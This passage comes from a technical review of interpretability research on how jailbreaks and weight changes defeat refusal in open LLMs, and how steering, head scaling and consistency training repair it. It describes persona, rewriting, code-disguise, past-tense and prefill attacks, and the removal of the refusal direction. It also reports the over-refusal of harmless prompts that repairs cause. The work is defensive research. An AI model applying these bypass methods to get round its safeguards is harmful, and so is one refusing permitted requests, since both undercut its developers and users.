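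The results are good evidence that one steering vector can counteract many attacks, and moderate evidence that the attacks share part of their effect on activations. They do not show that the attacks share a mechanism. In the 2024 preprint of the study, Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky even found that the shifts in activations cluster by type of attack.

### Features that predict success for some attacks only

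Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, argue that different jailbreaks exploit different features. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and report 10,800 attempts, which may include the 300 requests with no attack applied, since 35 × 300 is only 10,500. They tested five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, then trained probes on the activation at the last prompt token to predict whether an attack would succeed.

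The probes were at least 70% accurate on new prompts made with the same methods, and over 80% accurate in three of the models. Kirch and colleagues then left each of the ten most successful methods out of training in turn and tested the probes on it. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. Probes transferred better only in a Mistral model that, according to Kirch and colleagues, had no explicit safety training.

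This result is weaker evidence for separate mechanisms than it seems, because a probe can predict success by recognising the attack method. In Qwen2.5-7B, the median method succeeded on 10% of requests and the best on more than 60%. A probe that learned each method's success rate would predict well for known methods but fail on an unknown one, even if all the methods affected refusal in the same way. To rule this out, researchers could train and test on equal numbers of successes and failures for each method.

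Kirch and colleagues also used the probes to change activations. For a linear probe, they added or subtracted a fixed vector. For a small neural network probe, they adjusted the activations step by step until the probe's prediction reached a target. At strengths that roughly preserved MMLU accuracy, the neural network probes raised and lowered the rate of harmful answers more than the linear probes did.

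They conclude that the features behind jailbreak success are non-linear, meaning that no single direction captures them. But the neural network method also adapts its change to each activation, while the linear method makes the same change every time, so part of the neural network method's advantage could come from this adaptation. A fairer comparison would let the linear method adapt too, by moving each activation to a target value.

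The interventions also provide little evidence about how attacks work, because Kirch and colleagues tested them on 100 harmful requests without a jailbreak. The results show that the probes found something that influences compliance, but not that a jailbreak changes it.

The two studies are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest because they make different comparisons. Ball and colleagues compared prompts with and without attacks, which shows what successful attacks have in common, while Kirch and colleagues compared successful attacks with failed ones, which shows how they differ. If most jailbreaks lower the harmfulness signal whether or not they succeed, subtracting a shared vector could stop many attacks even if the signal predicted success poorly. This would also fit the weak relationship that Ball and colleagues found between the drop in harmfulness and the success rate.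 Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that there may be universal features their probes could not detect.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

Some attacks may hide the harm in a request, while others may stop the model from refusing even when it recognizes the harm. This is possible only if the model represents harmfulness separately from refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found evidence of this separation in Llama and Qwen models (*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, 2025).

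One study examined activations at two positions in the prompt. At the last token of the user's text, harmful requests that the model answered had activations close to those of harmful requests that it refused. At the last template token, the harmful requests that it answered had activations closer to those of harmless requests that it answered. Activations at the first position therefore seem to reflect whether the request is harmful, and those at the second whether the model will refuse.

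Adding a direction from either position made the models refuse harmless requests. To tell the directions apart, Zhao and colleagues appended a question about whether the prompt could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

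This shows that the two directions have different effects, but it doesn't show that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged. "No" is the correct answer for a harmless request, but the refusal direction might also make that word more likely. In a forum discussion of the paper, its authors agreed that the direction may work in this shallow way, by directly making words of refusal more likely.

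Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal signal was generally low on jailbreak prompts, while the harmfulness signal stayed high for some attacks. Ball and colleagues found a lower harmfulness signal for every successful type of jailbreak in most of their models. The two findings may be compatible, because Ball and colleagues measured whether the signal fell, while Zhao and colleagues measured whether the activation was still closer to the harmful requests than to the harmless ones. A signal that falls from 0.9 to 0.6, for example, can still be on the harmful side.

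*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both signals at layer 27 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B under three kinds of attack and found a different pattern for each.

| Attack | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Persona that claims to have no restrictions | High | Low |
| Request rewritten by another model | Low | High |
| Request hidden in computer code | Low | Low |

The rewritten requests succeeded even though the refusal signal was high. This contradicts the paper's claim that successful attacks suppress refusal while the model processes the prompt. It agrees with *JailbreakScope*'s results for Llama-2-7B, where role-plays suppressed the main refusal head but rewritten prompts left it almost unchanged. The two studies used different models and methods, so their agreement is good evidence that these attacks work differently.

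If the pattern is causal, copying the refusal coordinate from the clean run should restore refusal for the persona attack but not for the rewritten requests, where copying the harmfulness coordinate should work better. These are predictions, because Chua and colleagues only measured the signals in attacked runs.

Chua and colleagues also measured activations during the answer. For the persona and rewriting attacks, both signals rose to about the level found when the model writes harmful text in response to a plain request. The signals rose less for the code attack. The model may therefore represent the harm in its answer even if it did not represent the harm in the prompt. However, they plotted each kind of attack at the answer token where its signal was strongest, which may exaggerate the rise.

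### Recognising harm without refusing

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing without Acting*, also separate a direction for recognising harm from one for refusing. They compared models in their normal state with the same models after disabling attention heads involved in refusal. Let D_on be the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless prompts in the normal model, and D_off the same difference with the heads disabled. By the paper's own derivation, the two directions are approximately

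$$v_{\text{recognition}} \propto D_{\text{off}} \qquad\qquad v_{\text{refusal}} \propto D_{\text{on}} - D_{\text{off}}$$

The recognition and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of about −0.9 in early layers and close to zero in deep ones. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a reflex in the early layers that later separates into two independent signals. But D_off appears in the two formulas with opposite signs, which can make the directions look opposed. For example, if D_off is (2, 0) and D_on is (1, 0.5), the refusal direction is (−1, 0.5), and its similarity to the recognition direction is −0.89, even though D_on and D_off have a similarity of +0.89. The early reflex may therefore be an artefact. The separation in deep layers is more credible because Chua and colleagues also found it, using directions computed differently.

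Wu and colleagues then added the recognition direction while the models answered 100 ambiguous prompts, each with a harmless and a harmful interpretation. They recorded how often a model adopted the harmful interpretation and what it did next.

| Model | Harmful interpretations | Share of these that it refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42 | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 74 | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96 | 93.8% |

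Only Llama behaved as the title describes, usually continuing with darker content and a warning. In Mistral and Qwen, a stronger harm signal nearly always led to refusal. The harm and refusal directions were almost at right angles in deep layers, but the two signals remained connected in practice, since one signal can cause another without sharing its direction.

In another test, Wu and colleagues disabled the refusal heads and strengthened the recognition direction up to twentyfold. The models never refused, which suggests that recognition leads to refusal through those heads. The test does not show that the two signals are independent in an intact model, because disabling the heads removed the likely connection between them.

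### Three routes to an unsafe model

The attacks so far change the prompt. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) instead compared three ways of changing the weights of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B: reinforcement learning, supervised training and removal of the refusal direction. All three produced models that complied with nearly every harmful request, so the researchers could examine whether similar behaviour had the same internal cause.

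They gave the original and altered models the same harmful prompt and moved the altered model's activation *h* towards the original's along the original refusal direction *v*:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + \lambda\,(c_{\text{original}} - c_{\text{altered}})\,v$$

Here *c* is the coordinate along *v*. With λ = 1, this is ordinary subspace patching with the original model as the donor. A larger λ moves the coordinate past the original model's value. Kabir and Tiganj tried different layers and strengths and reported the best result for each altered model. They used random directions as a control.

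| Route | Original refusal signal | Effect of restoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction removed | Almost gone | Strong return of refusal |
| Reinforcement learning | Largely intact | Partial return |
| Supervised training | Weaker than after reinforcement learning | Almost none |

The order was the same in both model families. Patching had a strong effect in the models whose refusal direction had been removed. This result is close to a positive control, because the patch restores that direction, and it confirms that the procedure can detect a localised failure.

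The reinforcement learning result is more informative. If the original model's coordinate is 7 and the altered model's is still 6, a patch with λ = 1 adds only 1. These models seem to comply even though much of the original signal remains, so the main change may be in how later components use it. Similarly, the rewritten requests in the *HARC* experiments succeeded despite a high refusal signal.

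The lack of an effect after supervised training could mean that refusal now depends on changes throughout the network, as Kabir and Tiganj suggest. It could also mean that the model still has a usable refusal direction that no longer matches the original one. Computing a new direction from the altered model and testing whether it can cause refusal would help distinguish between these explanations.

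Kabir and Tiganj call their one-dimensional patch a "partly oracle-based" diagnostic because it uses the original model's activations on the same prompt. They caution that the patch alone cannot establish whether a model's representations of safety are intact, destroyed or repairable in practice. They trained each model only once. They also did not fully match the training settings, so the larger changes after supervised training may partly reflect differences in those settings.

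Other tests in the paper support this order less clearly. After reinforcement learning, the models still classified harmful requests as policy violations about as reliably as the originals, but after supervised training they did so far less reliably. However, the supervised Llama model's score on a test of school mathematics also fell from 76.9% to 2.4%, so it may have become unable to answer questions properly in general. Zhao and colleagues found that the internal harmfulness signal remained largely unchanged after harmful fine-tuning, so a model could keep that signal even if its answers no longer reflect it.

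Kabir and Tiganj also asked the models to consider safety before answering. This lowered the average harmfulness score on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Route | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 5.0 to 1.0 | 5.0 to 2.7 |
| Supervised training | 4.8 to 4.1 | 4.9 to 2.5 |

They describe the effect after supervised training as negligible, which is reasonable for Qwen but not for Llama. The supervised Llama model improved by 2.4 points, slightly more than the one trained by reinforcement learning.

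### When a failure looks localised

The kind of attack partly determines whether a failure appears confined to a small subspace. Removing the refusal direction is the clearest localised case, and supervised training is the least localised of the three changes to the weights. Among attacks on the prompt, the persona attack mainly lowered one signal, while the code attack lowered two. Attacks that leave the request readable are plausibly easier to localise than those that disguise it, because a disguise changes more of what the model computes, but three attacks are too few to test this.

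Layer depth also matters. In Llama-3.1-8B, Chua and colleagues found that the directions for harmfulness and refusal were most similar around layer 12 and had separated by layers 20 to 28. A patch along one direction at layer 12 would therefore change both signals and could make two different failures look the same. Ball and colleagues took their vectors from middle layers, which may have made the attacks look more alike. They found that vectors from early and late layers of Qwen1.5 14B were much worse at stopping attacks. But, as with LOCA, needing only a few patches at a late layer does not prove that the cause is simple.

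The change behind a failure can also be accurately described as one direction or as many features, depending on the level of detail. Each jailbreak vector is a single direction, but Ball and colleagues split it into a part related to harmfulness and a remainder, and both had some effect. Breaking the same vector into sparse autoencoder features might produce a long list.

Localisation is easier to find with a narrow set of prompts. The probes trained by Kirch and colleagues worked well on attack methods seen in training but poorly on new ones. The range of topics may also matter, since Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary between categories of risk, whereas refusal directions are more consistent. A study limited to one category could find a single harmfulness direction that works less well in others. Testing a subspace separately on new categories and new attack methods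 would show which of these it fails to generalise to.

Model families differ greatly even at similar sizes. When Wu and colleagues added their refusal direction on harmless prompts from one collection, Llama refused 96% of them, Mistral 42% and Qwen 18%. On a second collection, Llama refused 64%, Mistral 6% and Qwen 28%. Removing the harmfulness direction from the jailbreak vectors made almost no difference in MPT, unlike in the other models. The method may have found a poor direction for Qwen, so its low figures do not prove that its refusals are widely distributed.

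The evidence about model size is mixed. Ball and colleagues found the most similar jailbreak vectors in their Vicuna 13B and Qwen 14B models and suggest that larger models may represent attacks more consistently, but only the two Vicuna models allow a comparison within one family. Winninger's results for Qwen3 suggest the opposite trend for refusal, because deleting one direction had much less effect in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models than in the smaller ones. Chua and colleagues report that the harmfulness and refusal directions carry over to models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. This supports the separation of the two signals in larger models but does not establish that attacks on those models share a subspace.

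All of these experiments used open-weight models, mostly with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Applying their conclusions to the leading closed models is a guess. Outside researchers cannot repeat the experiments on those models without access to their activations, but the developers could.

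## Turning a located component into a repair

A patch that restores refusal cannot protect a deployed model, because the patch copies activations from a run on the clean prompt, and a deployed model receives only the attacked prompt. If software could reliably strip out the jailbreak, it could give the model the bare request, and patching would be unnecessary.

A repair has to replace the donor run with something available in advance, which could be a fixed vector, such as a refusal direction, or a change to the weights. Developers can also use clean runs during training, when they have both versions of each prompt, to train the model to work without them.

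The repair must also act at the right time. A researcher patches a run that they know contains an attack, whereas a change to the weights affects every prompt. A run-time intervention can be applied only when a detector flags a prompt, but then the detector may provide most of the protection. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, trained a probe to flag harmful prompts and added a refusal direction whenever it fired. In Falcon-Mamba-7B, a language model without attention heads, this lowered the success rate of one attack from 98% to 5%. But returning a fixed refusal message whenever the same probe fired worked equally well, so the steering added no protection beyond what the probe made possible.

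### Whether the located site is the best place to edit

Researchers first noticed a gap between locating and editing when they studied facts. Meng and colleagues had used causal tracing to choose a layer for their editing method, ROME, which changes one MLP weight matrix so that the model gives a new answer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether tracing predicts where such edits succeed. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and edited each fact at nine different layers. They scored an edit by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

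$$\text{edit score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

Here *p* is the probability of the new answer. An edit that raises it from 0.2 to 0.9 scores 0.875.

The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, which ROME edits by default, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13).

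The average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. However, tracing also predicted results poorly for other editing methods and goals, where it explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, and that an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. Tracing shows which activations carry a fact during a run, but changing weights elsewhere may work just as well.

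Repairing a jailbreak most resembles Fact Forcing, a variant of the task in which the edited model must give the original answer despite a corrupted input. Restoration has the same goal. Tracing was most useful in this variant, but still explained only about 3% more of the variation.

A direct test for refusal would measure restoration at each layer, train the same small repair at each layer, and compare the two rankings. The existing evidence is less direct. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that steering worked better at layers of Llama-3.2-1B where harmful and harmless prompts were easier to separate (correlation 0.945). Subtracting the refusal direction had no effect at layer 0 and removed refusal at layer 13. But both separability and the effect of steering increased with depth, which alone could produce the correlation. Foo and Lee's audio models also had layers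 with almost perfect separation where deleting the direction had little effect.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) ran a stricter test on truthfulness. They used probes to select the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads that best separated true answers from false ones. Adding a difference-of-means vector to the outputs of these heads improved the answers much more than doing the same to random heads.

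They then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. The random heads now worked about as well as the selected ones, and both nearly matched an edit trained across all the heads. Of 24 heads picked at random and edited one at a time, five worked as well as the full edit, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

The success of a trained edit is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour is located where the edit was made. Someone who only wants a repair may not need to locate the behaviour precisely, or may not need to locate it at all.

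### ASGuard, a repair that starts from attention heads

In *ASGUARD*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) both located heads and changed the model. They studied a jailbreak that changes a request's tense to make it a question about the past. Their method has five steps.

1. Collect harmful requests that the model refuses in the present tense. Separate those it answers in the past tense from those it refuses in both.
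2. In each group, compare the present-tense and past-tense runs to find the most important connections between components. This step uses a version of attribution patching that averages the gradient over 100 points between the two runs, which reduces the error from assuming a straight line.
3. Select the attention heads that appear only in the group where the attack succeeds.
4. Train a scaling vector for each selected head so that the model refuses the attacked requests. Leave all the original weights unchanged.
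5. Fine-tune the whole model on refusals with the scaling in place, then remove the scaling.

The scaling multiplies each number in a head's output by its own factor. For example, an output of (2, −1, 3) with factors (0.5, 1, 0) becomes (1, −1, 0). Each head's output in Llama-3.1-8B has 128 numbers, so scaling 11 heads requires only 1,408 trained values. The last step is meant to make the model learn another way to refuse while the scaling suppresses the vulnerable heads. The finished model doesn't need a donor or a separate detector.

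The table gives the attack success rate after each stage, in percent.

| Model | Heads found | Original | Heads set to zero | Scaling only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 42 | 29 | 13 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 51 | 41 | 37 | 8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9 | 38 | 34 | 26 | 19 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10 | 28 | 22 | 17 | 9 |

The full method hardly changed general knowledge, as MMLU scores stayed within 0.2 points of the original in all four models, although scaling alone had cut Gemma's from 72.2 to 50.3. The main drawback was over-refusal, which Park and colleagues measured with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The share refused rose from 28.9% to 66.8% in Llama, 12.9% to 70.5% in Qwen, 70.5% to 88.0% in Gemma and 43.5% to 69.2% in OLMo. These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the method as surgical.

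Ordinary fine-tuning could have worse side effects. It eliminated the attack in Qwen when refusals made up 30% of the training data, but raised the over-refusal rate to 98.5%. In Gemma, fine-tuning with 5% refusals eliminated the attack but lowered the MMLU score to 43.1.

### What the random heads reveal

Park and colleagues tested whether the choice of heads mattered by repeating the scaling and fine-tuning in Llama with ten random heads from outside both groups. All figures in the table are percentages.

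| Intervention in Llama-3.1-8B | Attack success | Over-refusal | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 28.9 | 68.2 |
| Scale the located heads | 13 | 66.2 | 64.3 |
| Scale random heads | 25 | 43.3 | 67.4 |
| Located heads, then fine-tuning | 8 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| Random heads, then fine-tuning | 5 | 89.0 | 68.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning (30% refusals) | 3 | 80.3 | 67.7 |

Setting random heads to zero lowered attack success by only 1 or 2 points, compared with 4 to 13 for the located heads. With training, random heads worked too. Wang and Veitch found the same pattern for truthfulness: a simple edit worked better on the selected heads than on random ones, but a trained edit did not.

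With the full method, the located heads still gave a better balance than the random heads, with 22 points less over-refusal and 3 points more attack success. But each row shows only one point on a trade-off, and less training with random heads might have reached the same balance. With scaling alone, the random heads did better, adding about 0.8 points of over-refusal for each point of attack success removed, compared with 1.3 for the located heads. A fairer comparison would use many random sets of heads and adjust the training until attack success was equal.

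The method for selecting heads is another weakness. In the group where the attack succeeded, the researchers attached a harmful answer to the past-tense prompt and a refusal to the present-tense one. In the other group, both answers were refusals. Some of the selected heads may therefore respond to the kind of answer rather than the tense. The best probe trained to recognise tense from the Llama heads reached 77% accuracy, where 50% is chance.

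The training and test prompts came from the same collection of 100 requests, and the paper describes no held-out split, so the lowest success rates may be optimistic. The repaired Llama was also more resistant to two other kinds of attack, with success rates falling from 15% to 1% for one and from 30% to 15% for the other. The same search had found almost entirely different heads for those attacks. Since the repair was aimed at tense but also weakened attacks involving other heads, it probably made the model more likely to refuse in general, which would fit the rise in over-refusal.

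After the repair, Park and colleagues searched Llama again and found only one of the original 11 heads. This could mean that the model had stopped using the vulnerable route, but important components often move during fine-tuning. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked such components in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on tasks such as arithmetic and sentiment. Connections involving attention shifted much more than those involving MLPs, even on a task that the model already did well. They did not study refusal, but if refusal components move similarly, the list of heads describes only the model before the repair, and a second repair would need a new search.

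### Training on whole representations instead

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, also began by looking for a mechanism in the attention heads. They suspected that jailbreak text works by drawing attention away from the harmful request. In three models, jailbreaks did redirect attention, but by about as much when the model refused as when it complied.

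Halving or doubling a selected head's output, or biasing its attention, had weak and inconsistent effects, even for heads whose removal mattered. Completely removing the top-ranked heads reduced compliance with new jailbreak prompts much more, and barely affected answers to harmless requests.

Park and colleagues found instead that scaling worked better than removal. But Gautam and colleagues multiplied a head's entire output by a single hand-picked number, whereas ASGuard used training to set a separate factor for each number in the output. The training probably explains the different results.

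Gautam and colleagues concluded that the mechanism was more distributed than they had expected, and turned to consistency training. This method trains the model to process an attacked prompt as the original model processed the clean one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[d\left(f_{\text{original}}(x_{\text{clean}}),\; f_{\text{trained}}(x_{\text{attacked}})\right)\right]$$

Here *f* is the quantity to match and *d* measures the difference. The clean run has a role similar to that of a donor, but the model needs it only during training. Gautam and colleagues compared four targets:

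- the words of the answer
- the residual stream
- the hidden states of the MLPs
- the attention weights

For the three internal targets, they matched the tokens shared by the clean and attacked prompts, across all layers. They trained only small additions to the attention weights.

The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on ClearHarm, one of three test sets, before and after training on jailbreaks.

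| Model | Before | Match the answer | Match MLP states | Match attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 51 | 61 | 52 | 23 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49 | 51 | 50 | 24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35 | 27 | 36 | 31 |
| Qwen3-4B | 6 | 8 | 11 | 27 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 34 | 36 | 30 |

Matching attention halved the attack success rate in both Gemma models but more than quadrupled it in Qwen3-4B. That model had refused nearly everything before training, so there was little to improve, and only 65 of 400 candidate prompts were suitable for training it. Matching attention also does not require the answers to match, so a model could satisfy the objective and still comply with a harmful request. Matching the answer or the MLP states did little for most models.

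Training on jailbreaks had little effect on general ability for any of the targets, changing average accuracy on three benchmarks by at most 1.3 points. But the paper reports no over-refusal scores for the trained models, so a fair comparison with ASGuard is impossible.

Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. A summary table gives jailbreak results for matching the residual stream, but the detailed table lists that test as not run, and the results are identical to those for matching the answer. In another experiment, training a model to stay calm after repeated rejection changed a ClearHarm score from 0.49 to 0.87. One table labels this score as attack success and another as refusal, so it is unclear whether the training made the model more or less safe.

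The results for prefill attacks are clearer. As with patching, the clean and attacked runs have identical activations over the prompt, so the internal targets provided almost no training signal. Matching the answer worked because it applied where the forced words had an effect. Those words raised compliance by 52 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B and 36 in Gemma-3-27B without training, but did not raise it in either model after training.

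A repair trained across every layer can still have an effect that is easy to localise. Gautam and colleagues also trained Gemma-3-4B to resist wrong answers suggested by the user. On prompts where training had corrected the answer, copying one residual stream activation at layer 26 from the trained model into the original produced the right answer in 78% of cases. The important changes may lie in earlier layers, as with any patch at a late layer.

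A single direction seems to capture less of the repair for refusal. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) describes experiments with a direction taken from the change that training produced. In one model, adding this direction before training caused only some refusals, and subtracting it after training did not remove the defence.

### What each repair needs from localisation

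Editing a component, intervening at run time and retraining with an internal target make different demands on localisation.

| Repair | Replacement for the donor | How it decides when to act | What the researcher must locate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a component | Changed weights | The edited model's own computation | A site where an edit works with few side effects |
| Intervene at run time | A fixed vector or rule | Usually a detector | A site that gives a reliable signal and a usable direction |
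| Retrain with an internal target | Clean runs during training | The retrained model's own computation | Positions and states where the two runs differ |

Localising an edit well may reduce its side effects even when it does not make the edit more effective. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) compared repairs for failures of AI agents. In a Qwen model, the localised edit trained 3.3 million parameters in layers that earlier tests had identified as causal, while ordinary fine-tuning trained 15 million. The localised edit scored 0.225 on the remaining burden, where lower is better, compared with 0.205 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.385 for steering triggered by a detector. Ordinary fine-tuning did more damage to behaviour the model should have kept. The paper also proposed two rules for predicting when a localised edit would succeed, one of them based on the depth of the layer with the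 largest causal effect, but both failed on new model families.

A localised edit needs to be compared with simpler ways of choosing which parts of the model to train. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), a study of removing facts from models, included baselines that trained random components, random MLPs, all MLPs or the whole model. The MLP baselines show whether training MLPs in general works as well as training the specific components that were located.

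In a run-time intervention, where the researcher measures the direction may matter more than where they add it. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, Bosco and Srinivasan found that a direction computed from attention outputs restored refusal, while one computed from the residual stream led to broken text. The attention direction had about the same effect when they added it at either site with equal strength. The failure of the residual stream direction is surprising, since Arditi and colleagues had controlled refusal with such directions in 13 models. The failure may depend on the layer or strength, so it is not a general reason to avoid the residual stream.

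Retraining with an internal target seems to require the least detail about which layers and heads matter. When Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B to resist wrong suggestions by matching MLP states, using all layers reduced the model's susceptibility by 87%, compared with 80% for the last quarter of layers. For attention, the last quarter did slightly better than all layers. The failure of the internal targets against prefill attacks shows that the choice of token positions matters more.

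## Testing a repair on nearby prompts and new attacks

A repair that blocks one harmful request may fail when someone rewords it. It may also work by refusing everything similar, including harmless questions. Average scores over large test sets can hide both problems, so a repair needs tests on prompts close to the original failure and on attacks its developers did not plan for.

### A benchmark built from real failures

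*PatchBench* contains 400 harmful answers from eight open models. The researchers gathered 27,870 prompts from 37 public datasets, kept 15,314 and ran those on every model. WildGuard, a safety classifier, picked out 6,380 answers that were unsafe and gave what the prompt asked for. A language model ranked these by how harmful they were. The researchers read the top 200 for each model and kept the 50 most serious.

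Each failure comes with 29 related prompts of three kinds. If the model had explained how to steal a car, for example, they might be:

- 19 harmful variants of the request, made up of ten paraphrases, two translations and seven versions with altered punctuation, capitals or spelling
- five harmless prompts with the same form, such as a request to explain how to wash a car
- five harmless prompts that reuse the harmful words, such as a question about why thieves steal some cars more often than others

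The harmful-neighbour correction score is the share of the 20 harmful prompts (the original and its variants) that the repaired model refuses. The benign-neighbour preservation score is the share of the 10 harmless prompts that it does not refuse.

Suppose the model refuses four of the variants before the repair and answers everything else. It scores 4/20 = 20% for correction and 10/10 = 100% for preservation. After the repair, it refuses the original and 15 variants, but also three of the harmless prompts with the same form. Correction rises to 16/20 = 80%, and preservation falls to 7/10 = 70%. A model that refused everything would score 100% for correction and 0% for preservation.

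Both scores have a weakness. Eight of the 20 harmful prompts are the original or differ from it only in punctuation, capitals or spelling, so a repair could score 40% for correction without stopping any paraphrase or translation. The preservation score counts any response that WildGuard does not label as a refusal, so a nonsensical answer counts as a success. The labels are fairly reliable, matching the majority view of three people in 92.6% of 202 cases.

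The paper describes its interventions as activation patching, but they are steering in the sense used here, because they copy nothing from a run on a matching prompt. The benchmark also doesn't pair each failure with a refused version of the same request, which could serve as a clean run. It can therefore be used to test a repair, but not to find where in the model the failure arises. Researchers could add the missing runs, since the four models in the main experiment refused 18% to 40% of the harmful prompts before any steering. A refused paraphrase could serve as the donor for the original prompt that the model answered.

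### Four ways of steering towards refusal

The researchers tested four methods. They fitted each method once per model and then tested it around all 50 of that model's failures.

**AST** (activation steering) adds the same refusal vector r to the activations on every prompt, with a fixed strength α:

$$h' = h + \alpha r$$

The researchers found r by comparing activations on harmless prompts followed by typical refusal openings with those on harmless prompts followed by typical openings of compliant answers. They added r in the middle half of the layers.

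**CAST** (conditional activation steering) adds the vector only to some prompts. Lee, Padhi and colleagues developed it in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) because AST also made models refuse harmless requests. CAST chooses the prompts with a second vector, computed from harmful and harmless prompts. It measures the cosine similarity between an activation and its projection onto this second vector. If the similarity is on the specified side of a threshold, CAST adds the first vector at full strength; otherwise it adds nothing.

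*AdaSteer* (2025) combines a vector that pushes towards refusal with one that pushes towards compliance. It sets the strength of each vector separately for each prompt, based on how far the prompt's activation extends along a matching direction.

**AlphaSteer** replaces the fixed vector with a matrix Δ:

$$h' = h + \lambda \Delta h$$

*AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen et al., 2025) chooses Δ so that Δh is close to zero for a set of harmless prompts and close to the refusal vector r for a set of harmful ones. This constraint protects only prompts that resemble those in the harmless set. For example, suppose the activations in that set all lie along (1, 0), and Δ turns an activation (x, y) into y × r. With λ = 1, a harmless activation of (3, 0) stays the same, while a harmful one of (3, 1) has r added to it. But a new harmless prompt with an activation of (3, 0.6) has 0.6r added, which may be enough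 to make the model refuse.

### Results close to the original failures

The table shows results for two of the models. Correction and preservation are percentages, and the MMLU column gives the percentage-point change in accuracy on that general knowledge test.

| Model | Method | Correction | Preservation | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | None | 18.2 | 98.8 | – |
| | AST | 87.1 | 28.4 | −17.20 |
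| | CAST | 58.5 | 76.8 | −0.52 |
| | AdaSteer | 87.6 | 86.7 | −4.00 |
| | AlphaSteer | 65.8 | 94.8 | −10.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 31.2 | 97.1 | – |
| | AST | 88.4 | 47.8 | −6.20 |
| | CAST | 81.5 | 70.8 | −0.07 |
| | AdaSteer | 88.5 | 65.3 | −5.81 |
| | AlphaSteer | 87.7 | 73.8 | −2.50 |

In Gemma, AST raised correction from 18.2% to 87.1% but lowered preservation from 98.8% to 28.4%. AdaSteer achieved the same correction and kept preservation at 86.7%, so most of the preservation loss from AST was avoidable. In Llama, every method lowered preservation by at least 23 percentage points.

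MMLU scores alone would not have shown much of this damage. In Llama, CAST lowered the MMLU score by only 0.07 points but preservation by 26.3. In Gemma, AlphaSteer lowered preservation by 4.0 points but MMLU by 10.2. Gemma still responded to most of the harmless prompts, but its answers may have become worse, which the preservation score does not measure.

The MMLU losses also conflict with Sheng and colleagues' claim that AlphaSteer does not compromise general capabilities. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) likewise found that AlphaSteer markedly reduced Qwen2.5-7B's performance. Both re-tests used their own versions of the method, and the second compared it with a competing proposal, so differences in tuning may explain part of the discrepancy.

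The ranking of the methods changed in Llama-4-Scout, a much larger model with 109 billion parameters. AST scored 62.5% on correction and 94.5% on preservation, while AlphaSteer scored 79.7% and 74.8%. Each figure comes from one strength setting, and a stronger AST vector might have reversed the order again. Plotting both scores over a range of strengths would give a fairer comparison.

The test conditions were also favourable to the repairs, because the researchers had tuned every method on the same kinds of prompts they tested, although the test prompts themselves were new. Harmless questions from real users could cause more refusals than the test prompts did.

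### Refusals triggered by words and by sentence form

A repaired model may refuse a harmless prompt because it contains a word such as "steal", or because its phrasing resembles that of the harmful request. With AlphaSteer, Llama-3.1-8B rarely refused harmless prompts because of their words but often did because of their phrasing. With CAST, phrasing also caused more of these refusals than words did in Llama, but words caused more in Gemma. Developers need different harmless examples to fix each problem.

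Safety training can create both kinds of trigger. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) took harmful training requests and removed only what made them harmful. For example, a request about stealing documents from an office filing cabinet became one about retrieving them legally. They then trained an uncensored version of Llama 3 to refuse the original requests. The model refused 3.6% of the harmless versions before this training and all of them afterwards. Mixing harmless examples into the training lowered the refusal rate to 71.4%. When the researchers also reworded the harmless versions to have less in common with the originals, the rate fell to 45.4%.

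These harmless versions also worked well as training examples. The trained model refused 95.8% of school mathematics questions when training included about 22,000 general examples, but only 1.0% when it included 248 examples based on the harmful requests. The improvement was smaller on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, where refusals fell from 96% to 56%, compared with 10% before safety training. However, the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse rose from 1.4% to 8.0% on one test set.

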